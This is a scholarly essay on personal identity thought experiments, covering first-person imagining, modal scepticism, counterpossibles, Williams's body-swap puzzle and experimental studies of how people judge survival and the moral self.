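Nothing has to pass between the prince and the cobbler in world w, where each may be going about his own business. The switch occurs when the reader stops imagining w from the prince's position and starts imagining it from the cobbler's. Because one reader imagines the whole sequence without a break, it seems to be one person's experience. A film can do something similar by cutting from what one passenger sees to what another sees, although neither has changed seats.

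These imaginings support even less than imagining being happy does. They don't show that I could survive a change of body, or even that anyone could, because the individuals in the sequence may be different people. The psychological theorist needs to show only that some human being could change bodies, since keeping the same body would then not be necessary for survival.

Parfit's Combined Spectrum shows how misleading it can be to imagine a case from the inside. Almost everyone who hears it described agrees that the patient is gone by the end, when a replica of Greta Garbo wakes up. But a reader who imagines going through the series herself, with each stage blending into the next, seems to survive all of it. She can also stop halfway and imagine that her life ends there. Because she chooses where the sequence stops, neither imagined outcome is evidence about whether the patient survives.

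Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne propose that we persist as long as our stream of consciousness does. One attraction of their theory is that nobody seems able to imagine, from the inside, ceasing to exist partway through a continuous stream. Weber points out that his own account predicts this inability whether or not their theory is true.

First-person imagining can also make real possibilities seem impossible. It requires a conscious point of view that we can simulate, so nobody can imagine from the inside being unconscious, or perceiving the world by echolocation as a bat does. Few people conclude that unconsciousness is impossible, because everyone has slept without dreaming, and a single example is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

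The restriction does, however, put animalism at a disadvantage. Anybody can imagine changing bodies, which only animalism's rivals allow a person to survive. But nobody can imagine from the inside the cases that only animalism counts as survival, such as having been a foetus without a mental life or being a patient in a vegetative state. A reader who compares the theories by imagining being the patient will therefore be unable to picture the survival that is distinctive of animalism.

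Weber has argued elsewhere that indeterminate survival is another example of something that wrongly seems impossible, and that this impression is harder to dispel. If he is right, Swinburne's conviction that there is always an answer to whether a patient survives may come from a limit on imagination. That would weaken the conviction as evidence for souls.

### How much this takes from Locke

Weber uses the account against Locke's theory as well as against Descartes. He argues that if we are material objects, changing bodies would mean starting as one object and ending up as another, which no object can do. He allows that philosophers who think objects are made of temporal parts, as a road is made of stretches, could avoid this conclusion by saying that a person consists of part of one body's history followed by part of another's.

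Explaining why body switching seems possible doesn't show that it is impossible, so Weber also needs a reason to believe that we are material. He says that there is no scientific evidence of immaterial things, that we apparently have a location and a weight, and that nobody thinks a particular rock could have been immaterial. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting souls, but they give much less support to animalism. Johnston holds that a person is made of matter and can still leave the human animal behind, and a psychological theorist can say something similar.

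Weber suspects that imagining from the inside affects our verdicts even on stories told from the outside, such as Shoemaker's Brownson story. He quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson, who doubted that such stories would persuade anyone who did not think they could imagine body switching "from inside, as it were". As a test, he asks us to suppose that the cobbler's psychology this morning matches the prince's psychology last night and was caused by it, but that it is an open question whether the prince's conscious point of view moved as well. Weber thinks we would then no longer reach a clear verdict.

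This test isn't neutral, because telling readers that the point of view is an open question suggests that there is a further fact they haven't been told, and a psychological theorist would deny that there is one. Readers of Shoemaker's story may also trust Brownson simply because he knows things about Brown's past that only Brown would normally know. Weber has shown only that first-person imagining could be responsible for our verdicts about transplants.

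Weber answers the objection that people may judge what is possible in everyday life by imagining it. A woman surely knows that she could have skied down a slope she never tried, and she may think so because she can imagine doing it. Weber replies that she imagines an ordinary human being skiing, and whatever is possible for ordinary human beings is possible for her. It therefore doesn't matter who the imagined skier is, but the subject's identity does matter when someone imagines Napoleon or a soul.

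Someone could also insist that the person in the imagined scene is herself, but this raises Kripke's original problem again, because stipulating who is in a scene doesn't make the scene possible. Weber can apparently imagine being the child of Angela Merkel and Joe Biden by picturing such a child and adding that the child is him. If Kripke was right that nobody could have had different biological parents, that child would have been someone else.

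### Ninan's defence

Ninan uses centred worlds to reach a more favourable conclusion about first-person imagining. He starts with Simon Blackburn's version of fission, in which the person with the left hemisphere wakes in a green room and the one with the right hemisphere wakes in a red room. When we imagine this from the patient's point of view, it seems that he could see green, see red, or never wake. All the physical facts could be the same in all three cases.

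If these are three different possible worlds, then two worlds could be physically identical and still differ over who survived. Nobody could find out which outcome had occurred, even by examining everyone involved. Defenders of the simple view can accept both results. Ninan wants to avoid them without dismissing what we imagine.

Ninan proposes that the two ways of imagining are evidence for two kinds of possibility. If I imagine something from the outside and am therefore inclined to judge it possible, I have evidence about how the world could be. If I do the same from the inside, I have evidence about how I could be. Lewis, thinking of the unfortunate Fred, wrote "how lucky I am to be me, not him". There is no possible world in which Lewis is Fred, but there is a world with Fred marked at its centre. Ninan suggests that this could make it true, in the centred sense, that Lewis might have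 been Fred.

In the same way, the three outcomes of fission can be the same kind of physical world with a different individual marked in each. To have three individuals to mark, Ninan supposes that three beings occupied the same place before the operation, and that one goes to the green room, one goes to the red room and one ceases to exist. He also sketches a version with fewer beings, in which the mark moves from one object to another over time.

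Weber thinks the principle supports too many possibilities. What we could be depends on what we are, and either we are material or we are not. Yet we can imagine being material as easily as being immaterial, so the principle supports both possibilities. It also makes "I could be Napoleon" true when Clas Weber says it, although "Clas Weber could be Napoleon" is false on the usual reading. Ninan can answer that these are different kinds of possibility, and he leaves open whether the centred kind is metaphysical or only conceptual.

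Descartes's argument fails whichever of them is right. Suppose both premises are about centred possibility. If I am my body, then any centred world open to me is also open to my body, including one with a bodiless soul at its centre. So we could accept the second premise only if we already knew that I am not my body. If both premises are instead about ordinary possibility, the second is true, but Ninan's principle no longer supports the first. The body-switching argument has the same problem.

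Ninan could accept this, since he wants what we imagine from the inside to be consistent with physicalism. He says his account is also consistent with animalism, with the psychological view on which continuity must not branch, and with Lewis's view that two people were there all along. But if the imagining is consistent with all of these, we cannot use it to decide which is true.

### Doubts about remote possibilities

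Peter van Inwagen, an animalist, doubts that we can know about remote possibilities in any of these ways. According to the *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), he accepts that we know many possibilities close to everyday life and science, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. He accepts that we know even some of the possibilities philosophers use, but he thinks we have no reasonable basis for believing that there could be disembodied souls.

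According to Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, van Inwagen holds that to learn by imagination that something is possible, we have to imagine a whole world in which it is true, in enough detail. His example is transparent iron. We can easily imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for making some and holding up a lump that looks like glass, but this doesn't settle whether the lump is transparent iron. To settle that, he thinks we would have to imagine its structure about as thoroughly as physicists do when they try to explain superconductivity.

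Imagining Brownson, the man who wakes up in Shoemaker's story, describing Brown's past doesn't settle whether he is Brown, just as imagining the lump in the scientist's hand doesn't settle whether iron could be transparent. But a physicist knows which details would settle the question about iron, whereas more detail about Brownson or the Replica would not end the dispute.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reject van Inwagen's argument. He assumes that something is possible only if there is a complete possible world in which it is true, and they think it is far from obvious that there are such worlds. Even if there are, he has not shown that we must know about the world before we can know about the possibility. They prefer a test of Williamson's, which they write as

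◇p ≡ ¬(p □→ ⊥).

A claim p is possible if and only if it is false that a contradiction would follow if p were true. To apply the test, we suppose that p is true, work out what else would be true, and check whether that leads to a contradiction.

In Brown's case, the result of Williamson's test depends on what we are allowed to keep fixed. An animalist will keep fixed that Brown is an organism, and will soon reach a contradiction if the organism stays behind. A psychological theorist doesn't think Brown is an organism, so she won't keep that fixed and won't reach the contradiction. The test shows how each could arrive at a view about what is possible, but they could agree on the result only if they already agreed about what Brown is. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri defend a weaker thesis than van Inwagen's, but it still supports his advice about method.

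Edouard Machery reaches a similar position from psychological experiments. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that verdicts on philosophical cases vary too much between groups of people, and with small changes in wording, for us to trust them. His explanation, much like Gendler's, is that the cases separate properties that we normally find together and rely on when we apply our concepts. He also argues that nothing can replace the cases. Analysing the meanings of words won't work, because meanings leave many strange situations undecided, and neither will choosing the simplest theory, since scientists rely on simplicity only where they have a specific reason to. He concludes that philosophers should set aside many questions about what is necessary.

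Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2023) reply that Machery's criticism is self-defeating, because it depends on claims of the kind he says we cannot know. In *In Defense of Modest Modal Skepticism*, Machery (2023) answers that his argument doesn't essentially rely on the method of cases, and that he doubts only claims about what is possible without restriction, not claims about what is possible given the laws of nature. His argument therefore allows that we may well know whether surgeons could move a brain.

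A reviewer of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* objects that we can learn about necessity without using cases. In Kripke's example, chemists discovered that water is H2O, and the general principle that identities hold necessarily then implies that water must be H2O. If we could discover what persons are in a similar way, we would know which thought experiments were possible without relying on anyone's judgment about them, and we would need the thought experiments much less.

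### If a case is metaphysically impossible

If no person could ever change bodies, then on the treatment of counterfactuals that Williamson adopts, anything we say about what would happen if someone did is automatically true. This follows from the standard semantics, due to Robert Stalnaker and Lewis, on which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so B fails in none of them and the statement is true. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible "if" clauses counterpossibles, and McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, call the claim that they are all automatically true the vacuity thesis.

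This result is hard to believe. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle, that is, construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. French's *Reflection* (2024) gives the sentence "If Sally were to square the circle, we would be surprised". On the standard account this is true, but so is the claim that we would not be surprised. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* uses a similar pair. If Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, the mathematicians of his day would have been surprised, but sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would surely not have been thrilled.

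Many philosophers therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In the worlds most like ours where Hobbes succeeds, mathematicians are surprised and the children are indifferent, so one conditional is true and the other false. Scientists seem to reason like this too. McLoone and colleagues gave 86 biologists two conditionals based on a well-known model in biology, whose "if" clauses many philosophers would regard as metaphysically impossible. The biologists did not treat both conditionals as automatically true.

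Williamson thinks that such judgements fail when examined. His example, discussed in *Williamson on counterpossibles*, is someone who answered "11" when asked what 5 + 7 is. It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would still have been wrong. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after enough similar steps 0 would be 1. We could then no longer distinguish giving no right answers from giving one. A defender of non-trivial counterpossibles can reply that we shouldn't keep using ordinary arithmetic in a situation where it has already failed.

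If animalism is true, the Brownson story has a related kind of "if" clause. We have to suppose that the man who wakes up is Brown, although he could not have been. We often make suppositions like this, as when we say "If I were you, I'd take the job". Kocurek argues in *Counteridenticals* that none of the usual proposals, even those that allow non-trivial counterpossibles, accounts for such sentences.

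But suppose some account does work. Then even if nobody can change bodies, it may be true that if Brown had moved into Robinson's body he would have remembered his own childhood, and false that he would have remembered Robinson's. We could reason sensibly about the story and learn something from it. The thesis *Thinking the Impossible* recasts thought experiments as series of conditionals partly for this reason. We still could not use the story to refute animalism, because an impossible event is not a counterexample to a claim about what is possible. Similarly, the fact that we would be surprised if Sally squared the circle doesn't cast doubt on the proof that she can't.

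| Use of a case | If the case is metaphysically impossible |
|---|---|
| As a counterexample to a theory of what persons are | It fails, because the theory has to be right only about what could happen |
| To derive a contradiction from a theory | It works only against a theory that implies the case is possible |
| To find out what our concept of a person requires | It can still work, if nothing in the concept rules the case out |
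| To find out what people believe or care about | It still works, because people can have beliefs about things that could never happen |

Parfit's main use of his cases is therefore safe, and so is most of Beck's, since Beck claims to learn only about our concept. Anyone using the Brownson story to refute animalism has to show that a person could change bodies, with evidence other than being able to imagine it. An animalist who dismisses the story as impossible also needs independent evidence, because the only reason to think Brown couldn't leave his organism behind is the animalist claim that he is an organism. Olson's argument that we are the thinking animals located where we are would provide that evidence if it succeeded, and it doesn't depend on claims about transplants.

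## Whether people's verdicts change with the description

Beck and Parfit can use even an impossible case to learn about our concept of a person, or about our beliefs, but only if readers' verdicts depend on the events in the story. If readers judge the same events differently when the description changes, it is unclear which verdict expresses the concept or the belief. Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) gives the best-known example by describing one imaginary procedure in two ways.

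Two people, A and B, enter a machine that extracts the information in each brain and puts it into the other. Afterwards, the person with A's body has B's character and seems to remember B's life, and the person with B's body seems to remember A's. Williams calls them the A-body-person and the B-body-person, to avoid assuming which of them is A and which is B.

### Changing bodies

Before A and B enter, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the people who come out $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which person should get which treatment. Suppose A wants the B-body-person to get the money, and B wants the A-body-person to get it. The experimenter gives it to the A-body-person, who remembers making B's choice and is delighted. The B-body-person remembers making A's choice, and complains that he chose as he did to avoid being tortured.

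Suppose instead that A asks for the money to go to the A-body-person, and the experimenter agrees. The B-body-person, who is then tortured, has to admit that he remembers asking for this arrangement. It seems that A made a foolish choice and is now suffering for it.

The same thing happens if A enters the machine to escape his anxiety and B enters it to escape his terrible memories. Afterwards the B-body-person is still anxious, the A-body-person still has the memories, and both are disappointed. All of this suggests that A and B have changed bodies, and that anyone facing the machine should identify with his memories and character, not with his body.

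### Losing your mind before the torture

In the second version, a man who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning, but this is no comfort, because pain can come without warning. He says you will have forgotten everything else too, but you wouldn't want to wake up after an accident in agony, even with no memory. He says you will also have false memories, as if you had gone mad and thought you were George IV. Finally, he says these will match another living person's life, because he will copy them from that person's brain. Williams thinks fear would still be the proper reaction.

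But the man has just described A's side of the exchange. A seemed to have no selfish reason to mind what happened to the A-body-person in the first version, yet he seems to have good reason to dread it in the second.

The man says "you" throughout and doesn't mention that somebody else will wake up with your memories. Williams considers whether either of these makes the second version misleading. He defends the use of "you" on the principle that no psychological state will prevent me from feeling pain, except one that rules out pain altogether, such as unconsciousness. Torture would therefore hurt whatever my beliefs and character were. Some fears, by contrast, do depend on psychology. If I am terrified of heights and hear that I will be on a mountain tomorrow, I will be less worried if I also hear that someone will cure my fear first.

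Williams describes six cases to find out whether it matters that the man leaves out the other person. In each, the A-body-person is tortured afterwards.

1. Surgeons give A total amnesia.
2. They also change his character.
3. They change his character and give him invented memories.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. The surgeons copy them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
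6. They do the same, and also put A's character and memories into B.

A surely has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and none of the next few changes seems to remove that reason. The same things happen to A's body and brain in the fifth and sixth cases, which differ only in what happens to B. So if A should be afraid in the fifth case, he should also be afraid in the sixth, which is the original exchange.

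A psychological theorist could reply that in the sixth case A has reappeared in B's body. But then the person in A's body isn't A, and since that person is exactly the same in the fifth case, he isn't A there either. Nobody else in the fifth case has a better claim to be A, so A must no longer exist there, and the theorist has to say in which case of the series A first ceases to exist. Williams finds it very difficult to deny that A exists in the first two cases.

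Perhaps the cases in the middle have no answer, as Parfit later argued about his own spectrum. Williams thinks this makes the puzzle worse, because A could do nothing with that information. If he knew that one of five people would be hurt, he could fear being that person, but he can't expect a pain that is neither definitely his nor definitely someone else's. Settling the question by convention seems even less helpful. Lawyers may have to decide who owns property after it has gone through strange changes, but A can't redirect his fear just because somebody has found a reason to call another person "A".

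The series may seem stronger than it is because "total amnesia" can mean different things. Tierney, Howard and colleagues, in *How Many of Us are There?*, mention brain-damaged patients who cannot recall a single episode from their past but still know what their personalities are like. A reader who fears the torture in the first case may be picturing such a patient, who has kept much of his psychology. The psychological theorist can agree that this patient survives and say that A ceases to exist by the third case, when his character has gone too. She would still have to explain what A should feel about the cases near the point where he ceases to exist.

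### What Williams concluded

Williams writes that he is "not in the least clear" which option it would be wise to choose. He ends with a suggestion, which he calls shaky, that favors the bodily view. He suggests that the first version is persuasive partly because the experimenter has arranged everything to fit the description "changing bodies", whereas the principle about pain is straightforward and nobody has shown what is wrong with it. So perhaps A, choosing selfishly, should pass the pain to the B-body-person, though this "would be risky".

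The puzzle threatens the method of cases whichever view one favours. A philosopher who heard only the first version would count the verdict as support for the psychological view, and one who heard only the second would count it as support for the bodily view. They would be judging the same event, so they could not both be right. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan 2021) reports that Carol Rovane and Gendler took the conflict to show that our judgements about such cases are unreliable, while Theodore Sider took it to show that there is no fact about which of the two theories is correct.

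Williams also noticed that he had told the version that favours the mind entirely in the third person, while the version that favours the body was about what "I" could expect. This is odd, because we might suppose people would emphasise the mind when they think about themselves and the body when they think about others.

Ninan thinks the second of these observations is mistaken, and he adds a third version to show why. The captor again says that he will torture you tomorrow. This time he says you will keep all your memories and your whole character but will wake up in a strange body and feel the pain there. The person who now has that body will wake up in yours and receive a reward. You would still be afraid. But the medical procedure is the same as before. From your own point of view, you can make sense of both the captor's claim that you will stay in your body and his claim that you will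 leave it.

If both outcomes are possible, the facts about bodily, brain and psychological continuity don't determine who is who. The simple view agrees, while the bodily and psychological views both imply that these facts do determine it. Together, the two first-person versions therefore favour the simple view over the other two. When the story is told in the third person, readers tend to accept only one outcome, that A and B have swapped bodies.

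Ninan doesn't claim that the simple view is true. He responds to the objection that he merely stipulates that "you" will be in the other body by noting that Williams also stipulated that "you" would stay in yours. We often describe possibilities this way, as when we say "imagine that Nixon lost the election" without first proving that the loser would have been Nixon. If we can follow such a description easily, that is some evidence that it could have been true, though Weber's examples, such as imagining being Napoleon, suggest that the evidence is weak. Even so, the third version removes most of the support that the second gave to the bodily view, because readers seem willing to accept whichever ending the captor announces.

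### The first experiments

In 2005, Blok, Newman and Rips tested how people judge brain transplants. People tended to say that the patient survived if his memories did, but not if they were lost. Tierney and colleagues describe a similar experiment from Rips's group, with the same result, in which surgeons put a man's brain into a robot. Unlike the Brownson story, these cases separate the brain from the memories. The brain was moved every time, so the difference in people's answers must have come from whether the memories survived.

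Nichols and Bruno repeated the comparison in *Intuitions about personal identity* (2010). On a scale from 0 to 9, mean agreement was 5.95 when the transplant preserved the patient's psychology and 4.09 when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but neither average is far from the midpoint of 4.5. Most participants may have been unsure, or they may have been confident but divided.

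They also tested a story like Williams's second version. Doctors treat a serious brain infection by shocking the brain, which permanently destroys the patient's thoughts, memories and personality traits. Later they give the patient a series of painful injections. In a review called *Personal Identity*, David Shoemaker (not the Shoemaker who invented Brownson) and Kevin Tobia report that 75% of participants agreed that "you" would feel the pain. When the patient was called Jerry, 72% agreed that he would. Most people gave the verdict that Williams expected, and it made no difference whether the story was about them. So the switch from "he" to "you" can't be what produces the puzzle. First-person imagining might still contribute to it, since someone who reads about Jerry can imagine being Jerry.

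The kind of question mattered much more. When Nichols and Bruno gave people the general statement that a future person could be you without any of your memories, over 80% disagreed. When they asked people to say in their own words what was required, over 70% mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality. The difference may arise because the injection story leads people to say yes, since it contains one patient before the operation, one patient afterwards, and nobody else who could be in pain.

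Nichols and Bruno concluded that if theories should be based on our intuitions, their results give some support to the psychological view. But the support may be slight, because when they asked directly whether psychological or bodily continuity was more important for survival, the majority for psychology was too small to distinguish from an even split.

Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, reply that ordinary people don't think psychological continuity is necessary. They argue that people use several concepts where Nichols and Bruno assumed one. If an illness destroyed a man's mind, people might keep using his name for the patient, which suggests they think he is still there, but deny that the patient is a person. In the paper's experiments, people did not require psychological continuity for identity, or even for counting someone as a person. Berniūnas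 and Dranseika also doubt that the usual questions separate numerical from qualitative identity, and they are sceptical about using ordinary people's verdicts in philosophy.

Tierney and colleagues are more optimistic. They think people have at least two concepts of the self, one as a collection of psychological traits and one as something closer to a living organism, and that context determines which one people use. In their experiments, some participants read that a person's core identity changes greatly around the end of college, and others read that it hardly changes. Participants then imagined that they had just been caught for cheating in an exam a year earlier. Those who had read about great change thought they deserved less punishment. But reading about change had no effect on how anxious people said they would be about a root canal, whether it was a week or a year away.

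The result fits the idea that we ignore our traits when we think about future pain, but it is weak evidence for a second concept. A graduate keeps her memories and most of her character, so a psychological theorist would also expect her to feel the root canal. Even if people have two concepts, A still has to choose who gets the money and who gets the pain, and saying that he survives as the first person in one sense and as the second in another doesn't settle that choice.

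### A test of both predictions

None of these experiments tested everything that Williams's puzzle requires. People contradict themselves only if they think psychological continuity is necessary in one story and unnecessary in the other. Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller, Caroline West and Wen Yu set out to test whether people think this in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* (2024).

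They used two stories, both addressed to "you". In one, doctors transplant your brain into an exactly similar body, and your old body is destroyed. In the other, doctors wipe your brain because of an infection. In each story, the procedure either succeeds or fails. When the transplant fails, your brain reaches the new body without any of your memories, beliefs or traits. When the wiping fails, your body doesn't continue either. The researchers also varied whether painful injections followed, which made eight versions. Each participant read one.

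Latham and colleagues recruited 1,517 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 165 who left questions unanswered and 619 who failed a comprehension check, leaving 733. In all eight groups, a significant majority gave the answer that they counted as survival, though the groups varied somewhat.

| Story | Question | Did fewer people say yes when the procedure failed? |
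|---|---|---|
| Transplant, no injections | "Do you survive the procedure?" | Yes |
| Transplant, then injections | "… will you feel the pain?" | No significant difference |
| Wiped brain, no injections | "Do you survive the procedure?" | Yes |
| Wiped brain, then injections | "… will you feel the pain?" | No significant difference |

Latham and colleagues say that the presence of pain seems to counteract the effect of failure, and they aren't sure why. But the groups that read about injections also answered a different question. People may have been more willing to say that they would feel the pain than that they would survive, whatever they thought about the injections. If so, people's verdicts depend partly on the question they are asked, although not enough to change what most people say.

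A second study used 1,109 of 2,311 recruits and tried three ways of changing the result. For one group, every story except the successful transplant stated that no stream of consciousness connected your mental life before the procedure with any mental life afterwards. Another group read about scientists who didn't care whether you survived, instead of doctors, in case people had been deferring to medical experts. Neither of these two changes made a significant difference.

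The remaining stories gave the patient who woke up a separate name, to make it easier to think of the patient as a new person. Participants then said whether the named patient would wake up or feel the pain, and whether they themselves were that patient. Latham and colleagues treat the first answer as a judgement about survival, but it is a poor measure of that, because someone who thinks the patient is a new person can still agree that the patient will be in pain. The second answer is more informative: 62.5% said they were the patient, and more than a third disagreed.

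### Consistent verdicts and featureless souls

Latham and colleagues conclude that people's verdicts are consistent, because people have a very minimal idea of what it takes to survive. The apparent contradiction was the main evidence that verdicts about personal identity are especially prone to bias, so without it, there is no special reason to distrust these verdicts. The researchers don't claim to have vindicated the method of cases, since there may be other reasons to be sceptical of thought experiments in general.

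Latham and colleagues suggest that people may believe in what Johnston called a featureless soul. Such a soul has no memories or character and can continue without bodily or psychological continuity, so it could stay with the patient whatever the doctors did. When a procedure fails, a minority may take the loss of memories as a sign that the soul has gone, which would explain why fewer people say that the patient survives. They also consider a view without souls, on which either bodily or psychological continuity is enough for survival and neither is necessary.

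The surveys didn't ask about souls, and the results have other possible explanations. Because every story was about "you", participants may have imagined being whoever woke up, which Weber thinks people can do in almost any case. Someone who believes that a person goes wherever his living brain goes would also have said yes in the failed transplant case, since the brain still reached the new body. Participants may also have followed everyday speech, in which a patient survives an operation if he comes out of it alive.

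A more basic worry is that just over half the recruits in each study are missing from the results. Latham and colleagues reply that other online studies exclude similar numbers. Nichols and Bruno also offer some reassurance about exclusions. They found that a third or more of the philosophy students they tested misunderstood the injection story, but the pattern of verdicts was the same with or without those students. However, the comprehension check in the first study asked what the doctors *expected* the procedure to do, so someone who never noticed that the transplant had failed could pass the check and then say that he survived. This problem can't explain the whole result, because in the version with scientists the check asked what the procedure had actually done, and most people still said that they survived.

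Participants also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't say they were unsure, or that the question had no answer, which Parfit would expect some of them to think. *Putting your money where your self is* quotes a warning by the psychologist Brian Scholl that forced answers to bizarre scenarios may reveal "getting-through-the-experiment strategies" more than what people really think about identity. A scale can at least show when people's answers are close to the middle, as Nichols and Bruno's did.

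The consistency that Latham and colleagues found is also between groups. Each participant read only one story, so the study couldn't test whether individuals would give the same verdict on different stories. If 60% of one group said yes to one story and 60% of another group said yes to a second, many of those who said yes to the first might still have said no to the second.

No one in these studies judged the exchange that puzzled Williams, either. The transplant story and the wiping story are about different events, so someone can say that the person survives in both without contradiction. The exchange combines them, since A's psychology goes to the B-body-person while his body stays with the A-body-person. If either psychological or bodily continuity is enough for survival, A is both of them, which is impossible because they are two people. The view without souls is therefore consistent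 only when the stories are not combined. Believers in featureless souls avoid the contradiction, since A's soul can go with only one of the two, but they cannot tell from the story which one.

A verdict that never changes would also be of little use for choosing between theories. Reid's officer and Shoemaker's Brownson were supposed to reveal what survival requires by showing when it stops or continues. If people say that the patient survives whether or not his mind continues, and whether or not his body does, they agree with neither the psychological view nor animalism. A philosopher would then have to either give up both theories or explain why most people are wrong about some of the cases.

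## Whether people's verdicts are about identity at all

People who say that someone isn't the same person any more usually mean that he has changed, not that somebody else has taken his place. In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that many psychology experiments on personal identity fail to distinguish it from similarity. If so, participants' answers reflect how much they think someone has changed, and even perfectly stable answers are no evidence about whether that person still exists.

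### Losing a conscience

Much of the dispute concerns psychological research on the moral self. In 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols described a future accountant called Jim, whose surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stored tissue. Some participants read that Jim was unchanged afterwards, some that he had lost his memories, and some that he had lost his moral conscience. They then rated the statement that he was "still Jim" from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). *One—But Not the Same*, by Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, gives the averages as 2.34 when he was unchanged, 3.68 when he had lost his memories and 4.77 when he had lost his conscience. Across Strohminger and Nichols's five experiments, changes in traits such as honesty and empathy made someone seem more of a different person than changes in memories, preferences or desires.

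If these verdicts were about persistence, they would be awkward for all the main theories. Animalists think that all three patients are Jim. Locke would have doubted that the man without memories is Jim, but not that the man who remembers everything and no longer cares about other people is.

In 2015, Kevin Tobia found that the direction of a change matters too. He adapted the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron spike through his head. After the accident, Phineas goes from kind to cruel in one version and from cruel to kind in the other. Participants then read that Art thinks one person went through some changes, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. Participants sided with Bart more when Phineas had become worse.

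De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, use this kind of result against Starmans and Bloom. A kind man who becomes cruel changes just as much as a cruel man who becomes kind, so the amount of change can't explain why people treat the two cases differently. They think people believe everyone has a morally good true self, and so see someone who improves as having found himself and someone who deteriorates as no longer there. They also take it literally when people who knew the real Gage said he was "no longer Gage".

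Starmans and Bloom accept that people believe in a good true self, but they deny that anyone thinks a man ceases to exist when he turns bad. He may be able to exist without the trait that people consider most central to him. Similarly, the cooking may be the most important thing about a restaurant, and its regulars may complain that it isn't the same place since the chef left, but they don't think it has closed. Starmans and Bloom compare the remark about Gage to "I'm just not myself today". But they allow that people may think severe dementia ends a person's existence while the body lives on.

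### Counting the people in the story

Schwenkler and colleagues looked for questions that would separate the two meanings. They gave Tobia's story to 301 people, adding that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn, and analysed the answers of 268. They replicated the original result. On a scale from 1 (agree strongly with Art) to 7 (agree strongly with Bart), the average was 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. Both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so most people seemed to see even the cruel Phineas as more or less the same man.

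The participants also said how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. About 93% answered "one" when Phineas improved and 92% when he deteriorated. They agreed equally strongly in both versions that the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn and had once had the opposite character.

A second experiment, with 171 people in the final sample, did the same for Jim. The researchers rewrote the story so that the patient "has" no memories or conscience, because saying that he had "lost" them would imply that he was Jim. People were again less willing to call him "still Jim" when his memories or conscience were missing. But 91% counted one person when he had no memories, and 93% did when he had no conscience. Only 86% counted one person when the patient was unchanged, so some who counted two had probably misread the story. Readers may also have counted human bodies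 rather than persons, and each case had only one body. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that losing a conscience eliminates the person.

Lithuanian allows a more direct test because it has separate phrases for the two kinds of sameness. When a speaker contrasts them, *tas pats* means the same individual and *toks pats* means one just like it. Berniūnas and Dranseika used these phrases in their reply to Nichols and Bruno. INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika* describes a later study, by Dranseika, Strohminger and Nichols, that applied a Lithuanian task to moral change. The study found that people who call a morally altered person dramatically different mean that he is transformed but numerically the same. Strohminger and Nichols had also conducted the original study of Jim.

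People can still judge that someone's numerical identity has changed. In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) describe a study of judgments about Tom, a brain-damaged man who receives tissue from a dead donor's brain. Most participants thought that his identity had changed when the donor's tissue replaced all of his brain, but not when it replaced 75%. These verdicts are much closer to those philosophers have discussed, and they give the brain a larger role than the moral self studies suggested.

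### Debts and duties

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to ask about things that normally depend on who someone is, such as duties. I owe my mother duties that I don't owe a stranger, and I still owe them if she dyes her hair. In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) reasoned that if people think a loved one has really been replaced, they should feel less obligated to the patient who remains.

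Their 290 participants each thought of someone close to them. In the story, a mad scientist kidnaps this person and a stranger and swaps their brains. Depending on the version, the two patients think and act as before, lose all their memories, or lose their consciences so completely that they show no reaction when the scientist threatens to torture people they used to love. Both then fall fatally ill, and there is only enough medicine for one.

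When asked which patient was their loved one, 76% chose the one with the loved one's brain if nothing else had changed, 63% if the patients had lost their memories and 51% if they had lost their consciences. The share who said "neither" was 18%, 32% and 40%, respectively. In every version, most participants would have saved the patient with the loved one's brain, but 23% would have saved neither patient if both had lost their consciences, compared with 5% if both had lost their memories. Everett and colleagues conclude that people were thinking partly about identity, not only similarity.

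The answers about saving a life don't show this by themselves. A woman might feel she owes less to a husband who would watch her suffer with indifference, yet have no doubt that he is the man she married. A second study asked 288 participants whether they would take one of the patients home and nurse him until he died. This time the loss of memories or conscience made no significant difference to people's ratings of whether the patient was their loved one, but it reduced the duty they felt to care for him. So people's sense of duty can weaken without any change in their verdict about identity.

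Everett and colleagues also doubt that anyone can strictly separate similarity from identity. They point out that on Parfit's view, the mental connections that make up a person's continuity come in degrees and tend to make the person resemble their earlier self. But even for Parfit, resemblance isn't enough. A stranger who happened to have my character would not be me, because nothing in my life caused him to have it.

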